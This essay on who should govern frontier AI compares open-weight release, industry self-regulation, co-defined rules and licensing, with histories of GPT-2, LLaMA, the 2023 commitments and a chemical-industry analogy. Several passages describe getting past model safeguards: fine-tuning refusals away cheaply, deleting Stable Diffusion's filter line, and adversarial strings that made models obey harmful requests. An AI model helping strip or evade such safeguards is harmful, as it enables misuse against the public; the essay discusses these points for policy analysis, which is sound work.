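# Open release, industry self-regulation and co-defined government rules for frontier AI

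## Three positions on who should set the rules for frontier AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few companies build such models, and people hold three competing positions on who should govern them. Supporters of open release want developers to be free to publish their models for anyone to download, and oppose rules that would prevent this. Supporters of self-regulation would leave safety standards to the companies. A third camp wants government to adopt or enforce rules that the companies help to write. The camps overlap, and some of their disagreement arises because people use the same words in different senses.

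### Models, weights and openness

A "general-purpose" model learns from a broad range of data, and people can adapt it to many tasks. In the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), who came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, defined "frontier" models more narrowly, as highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples include helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon and carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks. They chose "could" because a developer has to take many precautions before anyone knows what a new model can do. They also conceded that the definition was too vague for a statute. Laws on frontier models instead use measurable criteria, namely the computing power used in training, the cost of training, or the developer's revenue.

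Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, that hold what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights, along with suitable hardware and software, can run the model without the developer's help. Producing the weights takes much more computing power than using them. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, cites an estimate that training a large language model can take up to 10 gigawatt-hours of electricity, roughly what 1,000 American households use in a year, and adds that a finished model can run on a laptop. However, only smaller models can do so, and Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some published models need specialised hardware.

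An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. "Open-source AI" should mean more than that. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a definition of the term, requires that anyone be able to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose, so the developer has to publish the code and enough information about the training data as well. Critics objected when Meta called its Llama 2 model open source without releasing the training data or code. People in policy debates mostly use the term more loosely; Anderljung and colleagues, for instance, apply it to any model that is freely available online, even under a restrictive licence. The distinction matters a great deal to a researcher who wants to rebuild a model but very little to someone who wants to misuse one, which takes only the weights.

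### Who writes, checks and enforces

Under self-regulation, companies write the standards and police themselves, individually or through an industry body. Companies usually use a safety framework, a published plan that states which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do when a model has them. *Beyond Training* (2026), a comparison of ways to govern AI models once they are in use, defines self-regulation as an arrangement in which nobody has legal authority to compel anyone. Enforcement relies on reputation, contracts and pressure between companies.

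Companies help write co-defined rules, and a government adopts, approves or enforces them. Legal scholars call this co-regulation. An agreement among the European Union's institutions describes it as a mechanism in which a law sets objectives and entrusts others with attaining them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is an example. Lawmakers added these models to the EU's AI Act late, and formal standard-setting would have taken too long, so they provided for a code instead. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), industry participation significantly shaped the code, which leaves companies considerable discretion over how they comply.

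Licensing is stricter. A developer needs a government agency's approval before releasing a model or, in the stronger versions, before training it. Airlines, drug makers and banks work under such rules.

Any arrangement that involves a regulator is open to regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues distinguish capture from ordinary participation. They hold that companies have a proper part in making policy, and that capture occurs when companies use it to put private welfare above public welfare. Capture does not require bribery, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out in arguing against a central AI regulator.

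### What each position promises

Supporters of open release say it increases competition. When capable models are free to download, a start-up or a university can build on them without paying frontier prices, and cloud companies and chipmakers compete for the business. Supporters also say it improves safety, because defenders will have tools comparable to the attackers' and many outsiders will look for a model's faults. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) makes this case at length, and more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August 2026.

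According to *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025), supporters of industry self-regulation value it as a flexible mechanism that companies can use immediately. Under self-regulation, the people who know the models best write the safety rules. Its attraction for competition is that no agency decides who may enter the market. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* adds that a central regulator would face pressure from every trade that AI threatens, from law to health care.

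Co-defined rules are meant to combine the companies' expertise with the force of law. Safety duties would bind every developer they cover, including those that would never adopt them voluntarily, so a company that holds a model back for testing would not lose its market to one that skips the tests. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that government subsidise smaller organisations' compliance costs to keep the field open to newcomers.

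### Two questions

The debate is about whether the developer publishes the weights and who writes, checks and enforces the rules. Answering one question does not settle the other, although people often argue as if it did.

A company could, for example, publish a model's weights after the model passes tests set by a co-defined standard. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026) proposes something close to this. The leading American developers want an antitrust safe harbor, which would legally protect competitors that cooperate against security threats. The paper recommends granting it to those that commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after passing an independent risk evaluation.

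Other combinations of views exist. danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, wants government to stop the development of frontier models and sees no need to ban open weights to do so. (The author discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models.) OpenAI and Google, which sell access to closed models, signed the open letter. Anthropic, which also develops closed models, did not. Yet its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in July 2026 that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* reported. He also wants mandatory safety testing. Anthropic and many of the letter's signatories differ less over whether anyone should publish weights than over who should set the conditions.

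The Hindustan Times editorial *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* concludes that the real question was only ever who writes the rules. That seems hasty, because publishing weights is irreversible whoever writes the rules, so the decision to release them matters in its own right.

The two questions also overlap when someone demands an unconditional right to publish models, because that would leave rule-makers nothing to decide about release. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can both let anyone publish any model, whatever the government decides about the situation, and deal with catastrophic risks. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a government can reduce the damage in other ways, such as the screening by DNA synthesis companies that Anderljung and colleagues mention. But the argument holds for the release decision itself.

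### Democratic control

*Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* treats the dispute as being about democracy as well as safety and markets. It argues that people defend open models despite the risks because openness disperses power over the technology by letting more people use, inspect and modify the models. In its view, the debate over open and closed models shows that people want access, transparency and a say in decisions from AI, just as they do from government.

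The chapter's evidence does not fully support its conclusion. It quotes advocates and critics of open models, but its polling is about Congress and trust in different levels of government, not AI. The chapter also does not resolve the problem that publishing weights lets more people use a model, but a single company still decides on everyone's behalf whether to publish them.

The chapter's remedy is co-governance, in which ordinary citizens hold part of the decision-making power, help set the agenda and meet regularly over months or years. In Porto Alegre, Brazil, more than 14,000 residents a year took part in meetings that decided how the city would spend more than a tenth of its budget. Co-defined rules for AI, despite the similar name, have mostly shared power with companies. Even the chapter's own AI precedents fall short of its standard. One is a 2024 consultation in which a US government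 agency collected 332 comments before writing a report, but the commenters had no share in the decision.

### One model under four arrangements

A hypothetical case shows how the arrangements differ in practice. Suppose a developer called Tamarack finishes training a new model. During testing, staff ask it to examine a widely used file-transfer program. Within an afternoon, the model finds a serious flaw that nobody had reported and writes working code to exploit it. Further tests reveal flaws in other programs. Both the people who maintain that software and criminals would be eager to have this model.

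**Open release.** Tamarack decides whether to publish the model, without outside approval. Its staff may test it as much or as little as they like beforehand. The widest checking starts after publication, when any researcher can examine the model's internals. Maintainers can run it on their own code the same day without asking Tamarack for an account, but attackers can use it just as freely.

Tamarack can train the model to refuse requests for attack code, but a user with the weights can train the refusals away. The Harvard Law Review chapter cites Llama 2 Uncensored, a version of Meta's model that outside developers released without its safety features, and quotes a researcher at the nonprofit Palisade Research who put the cost of stripping the guardrails from even the biggest model at around $200. Tamarack can take down the download page and publish a safer version, but every existing copy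 will keep working. Opponents and supporters of open release agree about this. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that developers lose control once the weights are out, and the letter on Microsoft's website concedes that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Maintainers can still fix flaws in the software under attack, but the outcome depends on whether they release the fixes and users install them before attackers exploit the flaws.

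Under **self-regulation**, Tamarack still decides, but it has promised to decide in a certain way. Suppose its safety framework requires it to release a model with this ability first to selected software maintainers, who use it through Tamarack's servers, with filters that block requests for attack code. Tamarack's staff do the checking, perhaps with an outside firm that Tamarack chooses and pays. Because Tamarack keeps the weights, it can later close an account, tighten a filter or withdraw the model. It cannot take back knowledge of a flaw that a user has already found, or weights that a thief has already copied.

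The weak point of self-regulation is that Tamarack can change its mind. If a competitor launches something similar, Tamarack can rewrite its framework and publish the weights, and nobody can stop it. An industry body could expel Tamarack, but as *Beyond Training* explains, such a body binds only its members. It has no power over a company that never joined or a person altering open weights on a private machine. The paper also finds that three of the measures it examines cannot work under pure self-regulation, because each needs a trusted outside verifier. It rates self-regulation above the alternatives only for keeping models' written-out reasoning legible to the people who monitor it.

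**Co-defined rules.** In this case, Tamarack's promise has legal force. Tamarack and its competitors helped draft a standard for models that find software flaws, and a government agency adopted it. Tamarack makes the release decision within the limits of that standard, and the agency, or an auditor it approves, checks the test results. Anderljung and colleagues write that such an agency might have the power to demand information, inspect sites, publicly name offenders, impose fines and, in the worst cases, shut a developer out of the market.

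Most of these powers let the agency punish a company only after the fact. If the standard requires Tamarack to keep the weights of such a model private, the company's mistakes are about as reversible as under self-regulation, and the agency can order it to correct them. If the standard allows Tamarack to publish the weights once the model passes certain tests, and the tests miss something, a fine can't undo the release. Much therefore depends on how good at finding flaws the standard allows a model to be before its developer must keep the weights private. Tamarack helped write that limit, and might gain from a lenient one or from a strict one that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet.

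**Licensing.** Tamarack submits its evidence, and the agency decides whether to allow the release. If the agency refuses, there is no release to undo. If it approves and later regrets it, it can revoke the licence and end access through Tamarack's servers, but it cannot recall weights that the licence allowed Tamarack to release. Anderljung and colleagues note that approval at the point of release may also come too late, since someone can steal or leak a model before then, which is why they consider licences for training too. The maintainers also go without the model while the agency deliberates. The same paper reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities and warned that it could put an excessive burden on developers of the models that existed in 2023.

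Withholding Tamarack's weights has only a temporary effect, no matter who withholds them. Hedlin cites the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, which estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If Tamarack's model is level with the best closed ones and the gap stays the same, the maintainers have about half a year to find and fix the flaws before anyone can download a comparable model from someone else.

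## How open release began and what its advocates claim (2019–2023)

OpenAI tried a delay of this kind in February 2019, when it announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the weights, training data and training code. This surprised many researchers, who at the time normally published the models they trained. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed fake news articles, impersonation and automated spam among the possible misuses. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters (roughly, the number of its weights), but OpenAI released only a version with 117 million, along with a technical paper. It admitted that some researchers could reproduce the full model, but hoped to limit how many groups could do so at first and give everyone else time to discuss the consequences.

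Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that most of the academic reaction was negative. Critics said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. The company also had defenders, including The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

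OpenAI released the rest of GPT-2 in steps during 2019: a version with about 350 million parameters in May, one with about 770 million in August and the full model in November. Outside partners studied the larger versions between releases. People in a Cornell survey gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, and OpenAI cited the small difference as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies produced versions that wrote propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, but considered it too unreliable to use alone.

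After nine months, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but the reason was unclear. The fear may have been exaggerated, or GPT-2 may have written too unreliably to interest criminals, which is roughly what OpenAI thought. The delay may also have helped, but there was no immediate release to compare it with. By November other groups had released larger language models, and OpenAI said it was completing the plan partly to give others a full test case. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence also staged the release of a model, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but questioned the fanfare.

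### The steps between closed and open

Staged release is one of six levels of access that Solaiman (2023) distinguished in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* after looking at five years of releases. Solaiman worked at Hugging Face, which hosts models for download. In the table, "API" means a connection through which a customer's software sends requests to a model on someone else's servers, and "fine-tune" means to train a model further, usually on a small set of examples.

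| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Read whatever the developer chooses to announce | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Use smaller versions while the developer studies the risks | GPT-2 in 2019 |
| Hosted | Type requests into the developer's own interface | Midjourney's image generator |
| Cloud or API | Connect their own software and, with some models, fine-tune | GPT-3 |
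| Downloadable | Run, examine and alter the model on their own machines | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Do all of this, and also study the training data and code | BLOOM, built by over 1,000 researchers |

Staged release fits awkwardly on this scale because it is a schedule. GPT-2's ended with the model available to download. A developer can also restrict several of these levels to people it has approved, which Solaiman calls gating. Gating works better for a model hosted on a server than for a download, since anyone approved to download the file can pass it on. Leaks can also disrupt a staged release. Stability AI planned to stage the release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened.

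Solaiman found that developers had become more closed since GPT-2. Language models with fewer than six billion parameters were mostly fairly open, while more powerful models, especially those from large companies, tended to be closed. The most open releases came from groups founded on the principle of openness.

### From LLaMA to Llama 2

Meta announced LLaMA, a language model with up to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presented the release as open science for researchers who lacked the infrastructure to study large models. To prevent misuse, Meta (2023) allowed only noncommercial use and decided case by case which applicants could download the model.

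Meta's limits on access to the model weights lasted about a week, until someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them. Vice called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak and stood by its practice of sharing models with researchers.

In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the company should have expected the LLaMA leak (US Senate, 2023). They accepted much of the case for openness, including its benefits for safety research and competition, but complained that Meta seemed to have done no meaningful risk assessment and had built in few safeguards. For example, LLaMA would write a note from a supposed son begging for money, a request ChatGPT refused. The senators said less about actual harm. Three months after the leak,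 their examples were automated conversations on Tinder and a Stanford chatbot that its makers withdrew because it gave false and troubling answers. Open-source advocates told VentureBeat that the letter threatened their community.

Meta went further the next month by releasing Llama 2 for anyone to download, this time allowing commercial use with some exceptions. The main ones, according to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), were that companies with more than 700 million monthly users could not use the model commercially, and nobody could use its output to train other large language models. Such terms matter to a law-abiding company but do little for safety. Seger and colleagues point out that a licence is hard to enforce once the model is on private machines, and that someone planning serious harm will ignore it.

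Meta also had commercial reasons to publish. The senators noted that its chief AI scientist had called open models key to its commercial success. Seger and colleagues explain that outside programmers can improve the model for free, and that the developer can then build those improvements into its own products and hire people who already know its tools.

### The arguments for openness

In October 2023, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* in defence of openness, the same week that governments were meeting in Britain to discuss AI safety. The statement eventually collected at least 1,821 signatures. Yann LeCun of Meta and Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral, who both worked for companies with a stake in the matter, signed it. So did the security expert Bruce Schneier, the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, and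 the digital ministers of France and Taiwan.

The signatories acknowledged that people can abuse open models, but said the same was true of proprietary technology and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called openness "an antidote, not a poison". They also said they disagreed about how developers should manage and release open-source AI, so signing did not commit them to publishing every model. In Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI*, two signatories called for well-designed regulation and wrote that self-regulation "isn't really governance at all".

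The statement is short and offers no evidence for its claims about safety. Each claim is easier to assess separately, by asking what a developer would have to publish for it to be true. Solaiman distinguishes between access to the model itself, the material needed to analyse its risks (such as training data and test results), and the material needed to replicate it (such as training code and settings).

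Outsiders can search effectively for a model's faults with only its weights. Some of a model's abilities appear only after fine-tuning, and people with the weights can look for them without asking permission. In 2023, researchers used the weights of Llama 2 and another open model, Vicuna, to compute strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests. The strings also worked on closed models, including GPT-4 and Claude. Open weights had helped to reveal a weakness in closed models, but an attacker could use the same method.

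With a model's weights, a researcher can measure whether it treats groups of people differently, but finding out which texts caused this requires the training data. Even publishing the data might not be enough, because, as Solaiman notes, few tools exist for analysing datasets of that size.

Closed developers can invite scrutiny as well. OpenAI had outside specialists test GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before release, and a trial scheme that rewarded the public for reporting problems with ChatGPT drew over 1,500 submissions. OpenAI thought the submissions added little to what its own testers had found. The weakness of invited testing is that the developer chooses the testers. Seger and colleagues warn that a company could choose a friendly auditor, and they want governments to consider making audits mandatory.

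How much researchers gain from direct access depends on what they study. An API is often enough to measure a model's performance by asking it questions. Work on aligning a model with its users' values usually involves fine-tuning, which some APIs permit. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, requires the weights because researchers have to inspect and change its internal numerical values. But in 2023, interpretability techniques did not work well on the largest models, and many academics lacked the computing power to run them. These limits reduced the immediate benefit of opening the most capable models.

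Researchers need more than a model's weights to study how training shaped it. Seger and colleagues mention researchers who wanted to know what difference it made to train a model to follow instructions. The researchers could not answer this by comparing two of OpenAI's models because, without a description of how OpenAI had made each one, they could not tell whether the models differed in other ways too.

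Advocates argue that open release frees users from dependence on one supplier. Of their arguments, this one depends least on the developer releasing anything besides the weights. A business that builds on a hosted model must accept the developer's prices, filters and decisions to withdraw it. Within the licence, a business with its own copy can adapt the model as it likes and keep using it, because the developer cannot take the weights back. Seger and colleagues estimate that the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, yet anyone could run it on two rented chips for about $4 an hour.

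This independence covers only the model the business already has. In 2023, the computing power to train a frontier model cost between $10 million and $100 million, so few users could build a successor themselves. If Meta stopped publishing its models, they would still have Llama 2, but it would fall behind newer models.

The broadest claim is that openness spreads control. Emad Mostaque, who led Stability AI, said the company had released Stable Diffusion because it trusted the community more than "a centralized, unelected entity". To examine this claim, Seger and colleagues separate four things that people might want to spread: the development of AI, its use, its profits and decisions about how to govern it. Open release helps most with development, because many more people can modify a model, and least with governance, because the public gains little say over what companies build. Publishing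 data and code would let outsiders see more of the choices that went into a model, but would not give them the computing power to build one with different choices.

### The case against releasing the most capable models

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement. By March 2023 he thought OpenAI's earlier openness had been a mistake. "Flat out, we were wrong," he said in an interview with The Verge, reproduced on downes.ca. He argued that AI would at some point become extremely powerful, and he expected it to be obvious to everyone within a few years that open-sourcing it was unwise.

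The following month he made a more qualified case in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023). He agreed that openness stops power from concentrating among those who build AI, but said it would be irresponsible to open powerful future models, and that existing models were not yet that capable. OpenAI had already closed its own models, so the danger they posed at the time cannot fully explain that decision. Seger and colleagues attribute large laboratories' move away from open release to competition as well as worries about misuse.

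Their paper details the objection that a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer close accounts, watch for suspicious requests or inspect the data people use for fine-tuning. Some safeguards are also easy to remove. Users could remove Stable Diffusion's safety filter by deleting one line of code.

Updates don't solve the problem either. People install software patches because the patches protect them, but a safety update to a model often removes an ability, and users who want that ability have a reason to keep the old version.

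Mozilla answered that people are just as likely to abuse proprietary technology. The senators also listed cases of people misusing ChatGPT for malware and fraud. But this does not answer the objection, which is about what a developer can do after the abuse begins. A better reply is that withholding weights only delays public access to them, and in LLaMA's case the delay was about a week.

The deeper disagreement is over whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. Seger and colleagues rely on an earlier analysis by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who argued that the answer depends on several conditions:

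- whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and whether they can use it;
- how many extra people will work on defences;
- whether good fixes exist, and how easily they spread.

Open-source software usually meets these conditions. Attackers can often find its flaws without help, and patches tend to fix them completely and reach users automatically. Large AI models meet the conditions less well, because nobody fully understands how they work and most fixes are partial. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing more capable models would favour attackers.

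That reasoning is strongest for flaws in the model itself. It is weaker when a model finds flaws in ordinary software, as Tamarack's did, because defenders can patch those. Defences against a new pathogen would take far longer to develop and distribute. A single verdict on "open-source AI" would therefore obscure large differences between dangers. Seger and colleagues themselves say the balance will differ by model and by use.

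They thought that open-sourcing had so far done more good than harm, and that the models of 2023 arguably remained below the level of the most extreme risks, so they did not ask for a general ban. They were concerned about the next generation of models. They wanted developers to assess these before release, including what others could turn them into by fine-tuning, and to keep the riskiest closed until society has better defences. Because some developers might not do this voluntarily, they wanted governments to enforce it through measures ranging from liability law to licensing.

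## Licensing proposals and voluntary company commitments (2023)

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government might require licences and tests for developing and releasing models above a certain capability level, The Washington Times (2023) reported. Brookings, a think tank, quotes him asking for a new agency that could grant and revoke licences. According to GeekWire (2023), he thought oversight should focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI.

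Senators of both parties supported a federal AI agency, including the Republican Lindsey Graham and the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Durbin said he could not recall large corporations ever coming to Congress to "plead with us to regulate them", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. He was unhappy with the result of Congress's decision to shield online platforms from liability when they were new, but he doubted that Congress could respond to AI quickly and with enough expertise.

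Christina Montgomery of IBM instead asked for rules "at the point of risk", where someone uses AI. Under that approach, a hospital's diagnostic tool might face strict rules while the general-purpose model it was built on faced none.

### The case for regulating the models themselves

Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues explained why rules on particular uses could leave a gap. A developer may not know what its model can do, because some abilities improve suddenly as models grow, nobody can test for every task, and users keep finding techniques that developers missed, such as asking a model to reason step by step. Safeguards can also fail against people determined to get round them. Dangerous abilities can spread to people no regulator can reach if a developer publishes the weights, a thief steals them or a competitor catches up. For example, DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 about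 seven months after OpenAI announced it.

"Frontier AI Regulation" proposed safety standards, ways to keep regulators informed, and enforcement. Developers, academics, safety experts and consumer representatives would write the standards together and revise them often. The first standards would have developers assess a model for dangerous abilities, let outside experts examine it, base the release decision on the results, and repeat the assessment when new information appeared. Regulators would get information from disclosures, audits and protected whistleblowers. Enforcement could start with voluntary certification, but according to the paper, penalties or licences would probably be needed as well.

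They thought self-regulation would probably be insufficient, though they argued this only briefly. They reasoned that companies pursuing innovation can harm the public without bearing the consequences themselves, and that a standard helps only if developers comply with it. They still valued self-regulation as a foundation for law. EU product-safety rules, for example, have relied on technical standards since the 1980s.

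"Frontier AI Regulation" also discusses the risks of regulating too soon. Early rules could lock in poor tests and burden safety research, and companies could more easily capture an agency that lacked its own experts. The paper's suggested precautions include independent expertise and a waiting period before former regulators can work for companies they regulated.

Others found practical problems with licensing. A common model is American drug regulation, under which a company may sell a drug only after trials that satisfy the Food and Drug Administration. Carpenter (2024) found that this model fits frontier AI poorly in several respects, partly because the product is hard to define and nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), American free-speech law would not rule out licensing, but an agency would need legal authority,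 and the government would have to define when developers acquire a legal interest in their models. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that a single AI regulator could duplicate or contradict the work of existing agencies, and favours incident reports and outside audits under government oversight.

### What the companies promised instead

Congress did not create a licensing agency in 2023. Instead, on 21 July, the White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to:

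- test their models before release, using both their own staff and outside experts, for dangers including biological and cyber risks;
- share information about risks and safeguards with governments and each other;
- protect unreleased weights against theft;
- make it easy for outsiders to find and report flaws;
- develop ways, such as watermarks, to show that AI had made a sound or image;
- publish their models' abilities, limits and appropriate uses;
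- do research on bias, privacy and other risks to society;
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI, joined in September.

The commitments did not specify any test result that would require a company to withhold a model. They included no deadlines, inspector or penalties, and later checks found that the companies kept their promises unevenly. Promises about particular models covered only future models more powerful than any then available. The commitments also did not restrict open release. Meta signed them three days after it published Llama 2's weights, and the security promise applied only to weights that a company had chosen not to release.

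Five days after the White House announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body open only to companies that built frontier models. It aimed to support safety research, identify good practices and share what members learned with governments, academics and the public. In October it appointed a director and announced a research fund of more than $10 million. The Forum had no power to fine members that skipped safety tests.

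Unlike the White House list, company safety frameworks included a condition under which a developer would stop. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into levels loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels and required stronger security and safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic said that if a model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle, it would pause training or delay release until the safeguards were strong enough.

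OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Under it, OpenAI would score models from low to critical on cyberattacks, biological and other weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. It would release a model only if it scored medium or below after safeguards, and would stop developing one that stayed critical. Both companies wrote their own thresholds, ran their own tests and could amend the documents.

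OpenAI's framework let its board overrule management's safety decisions. A month earlier, the board had fired Altman, but he returned within days and most of the board left. Lawfare took the episode as evidence of the limits of self-regulation. It provides little evidence about whether published safety rules work, because the board was not enforcing one. But it shows how weak a board's formal authority can be when most of a company's staff and its main investor oppose it.

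Governments asked for somewhat more that autumn. In October, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers who trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to report to the government and share their safety test results. Anderljung and colleagues had mentioned the same figure as probably more than any existing model had used. At a summit in Britain days later, most major American developers signed a non-binding agreement to let governments test models before release, according to Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*. Platformer had called the American approach gentle and on the industry's own terms. Many people in the industry disagreed. Some complained that the order set an arbitrary limit on future models, although it required only reports above the threshold.

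### Why a company might keep its promises

Concern for their reputation and the threat of legislation are supposed to give companies a reason to keep their promises, since expertise and speed, the usual arguments for self-regulation, do not by themselves provide one. An accident at one company can lead to public anger and new laws that affect all of them, so each has a reason to care how the others behave.

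Nash studied environmental codes in American trade associations and found that associations adopted them in industries that the public thought unsafe or untrustworthy. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), describe how such codes might work without penalties. Executives can embarrass a colleague whose company lags behind, new norms can take hold inside companies, and weaker companies can learn from better ones at meetings about the code. This learning costs companies little when the safer method also saves money.

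According to the same paper, this can go wrong in three ways. If an association cannot keep out bad performers, they may join to hide behind its good name, which economists call adverse selection. If it cannot observe what members do, they may adopt the code on paper without doing the work it requires, which is moral hazard. And a company can benefit from the industry's improved reputation while leaving the expense to others. This can happen even if the companies are not unusually selfish, as a small example shows.

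### Two companies and a race

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, are each about to launch a model. Each can finish its safety tests or skip them and launch early. The invented numbers below are their profits in hundreds of millions of dollars, after subtracting each company's own expected accident costs, with Alder's listed first.

| | Birch tests | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder tests** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
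| **Alder races** | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

Alder and Birch would both rather test together and earn 6 each than race together and earn 3 each. But racing earns Alder 8 instead of 6 if Birch tests, and 3 instead of nothing if Birch races. The same is true for Birch, so both race and earn 3 each. They would do so even if they had promised to test, because a promise doesn't change the payoffs.

Now suppose that every company that races is caught and penalized 4. If the other company tests, racing earns 4, less than the 6 from testing. If the other company races, racing earns −1, less than the 0 from testing. Both companies therefore test. With a penalty of 2.5, racing would earn 5.5 against a company that tests and 0.5 against one that races, so each company would test only if it trusted the other to do so. The penalty could be a fine or the loss of customers or government contracts, but it has to be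 likely. If only one racer in four is caught, a penalty of 4 averages 1, racing alone earns 7, and both companies go back to racing.

Verification can help even without a penalty. If an inspector whom both companies trust can see, before either launches, whether each has finished its tests, Alder can promise to test for as long as the inspector confirms that Birch is testing too. Neither can then race alone, because the other would find out in time to race as well. Each company is left to choose between 6 if both test and 3 if both race, so both test. If the inspector discovers the cheating only after the launch, Birch can still retaliate with its next model. Alder would gain 2 once and lose 3 in every later round, which would leave it worse off unless one early launch is enough to win the market permanently.

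The example assumes that the companies do better if they all test. That may be false if outsiders suffer most of the harm from an accident. The companies might then earn more if they all raced, and even an industry body with perfect information and the power to impose large fines would have no reason to stop them.

### What happened in the chemical industry

King and Lenox studied what happened to a chemical industry code that had no penalties. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most of the public did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the industry's American trade association required all its members to adopt the code, Responsible Care, which had more than 100 management practices.

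The practices required companies to take certain actions but didn't limit how much pollution they could emit. Members set their own targets and assessed their own progress, with no outside review required. The association had expelled no members for falling short. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors may punish one another.

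American factories have to report their toxic emissions to the government, so King and Lenox could compare members of the programme with non-members. They used reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, and weighted chemicals by toxicity. They estimated each plant's expected emissions from its size and industry, then measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate. About 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

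Members of Responsible Care tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than other companies in the same lines of business. After 1990 they reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, so the study is better evidence that the programme failed to help than that it did harm. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members' reductions sped up after the programme began, while members' continued at about the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted outside pressure onto companies that had not joined.

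These findings warrant caution because the statistical models explained little of the variation between companies, and members may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members. The study also did not measure accidents or workers' safety, where the programme might have had better results. A defender of the programme partly accepted the criticism, telling the Duke Chronicle (2002) that the programme had since replaced its old codes and added a security programme with third-party verification.

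As with Responsible Care, companies adopted the AI commitments of 2023 under public suspicion, chose their own targets and reported on themselves. AI companies had better prospects in one respect, because a handful of developers can watch and embarrass each other more easily than 160 chemical companies can. But the law already required factories to report their pollution in pounds, and nobody had a comparable measure of how dangerous a model was, so an AI company that fell behind on its commitments would have been harder to catch. Frontier developers were also racing to launch new products, which makes cheating more tempting.

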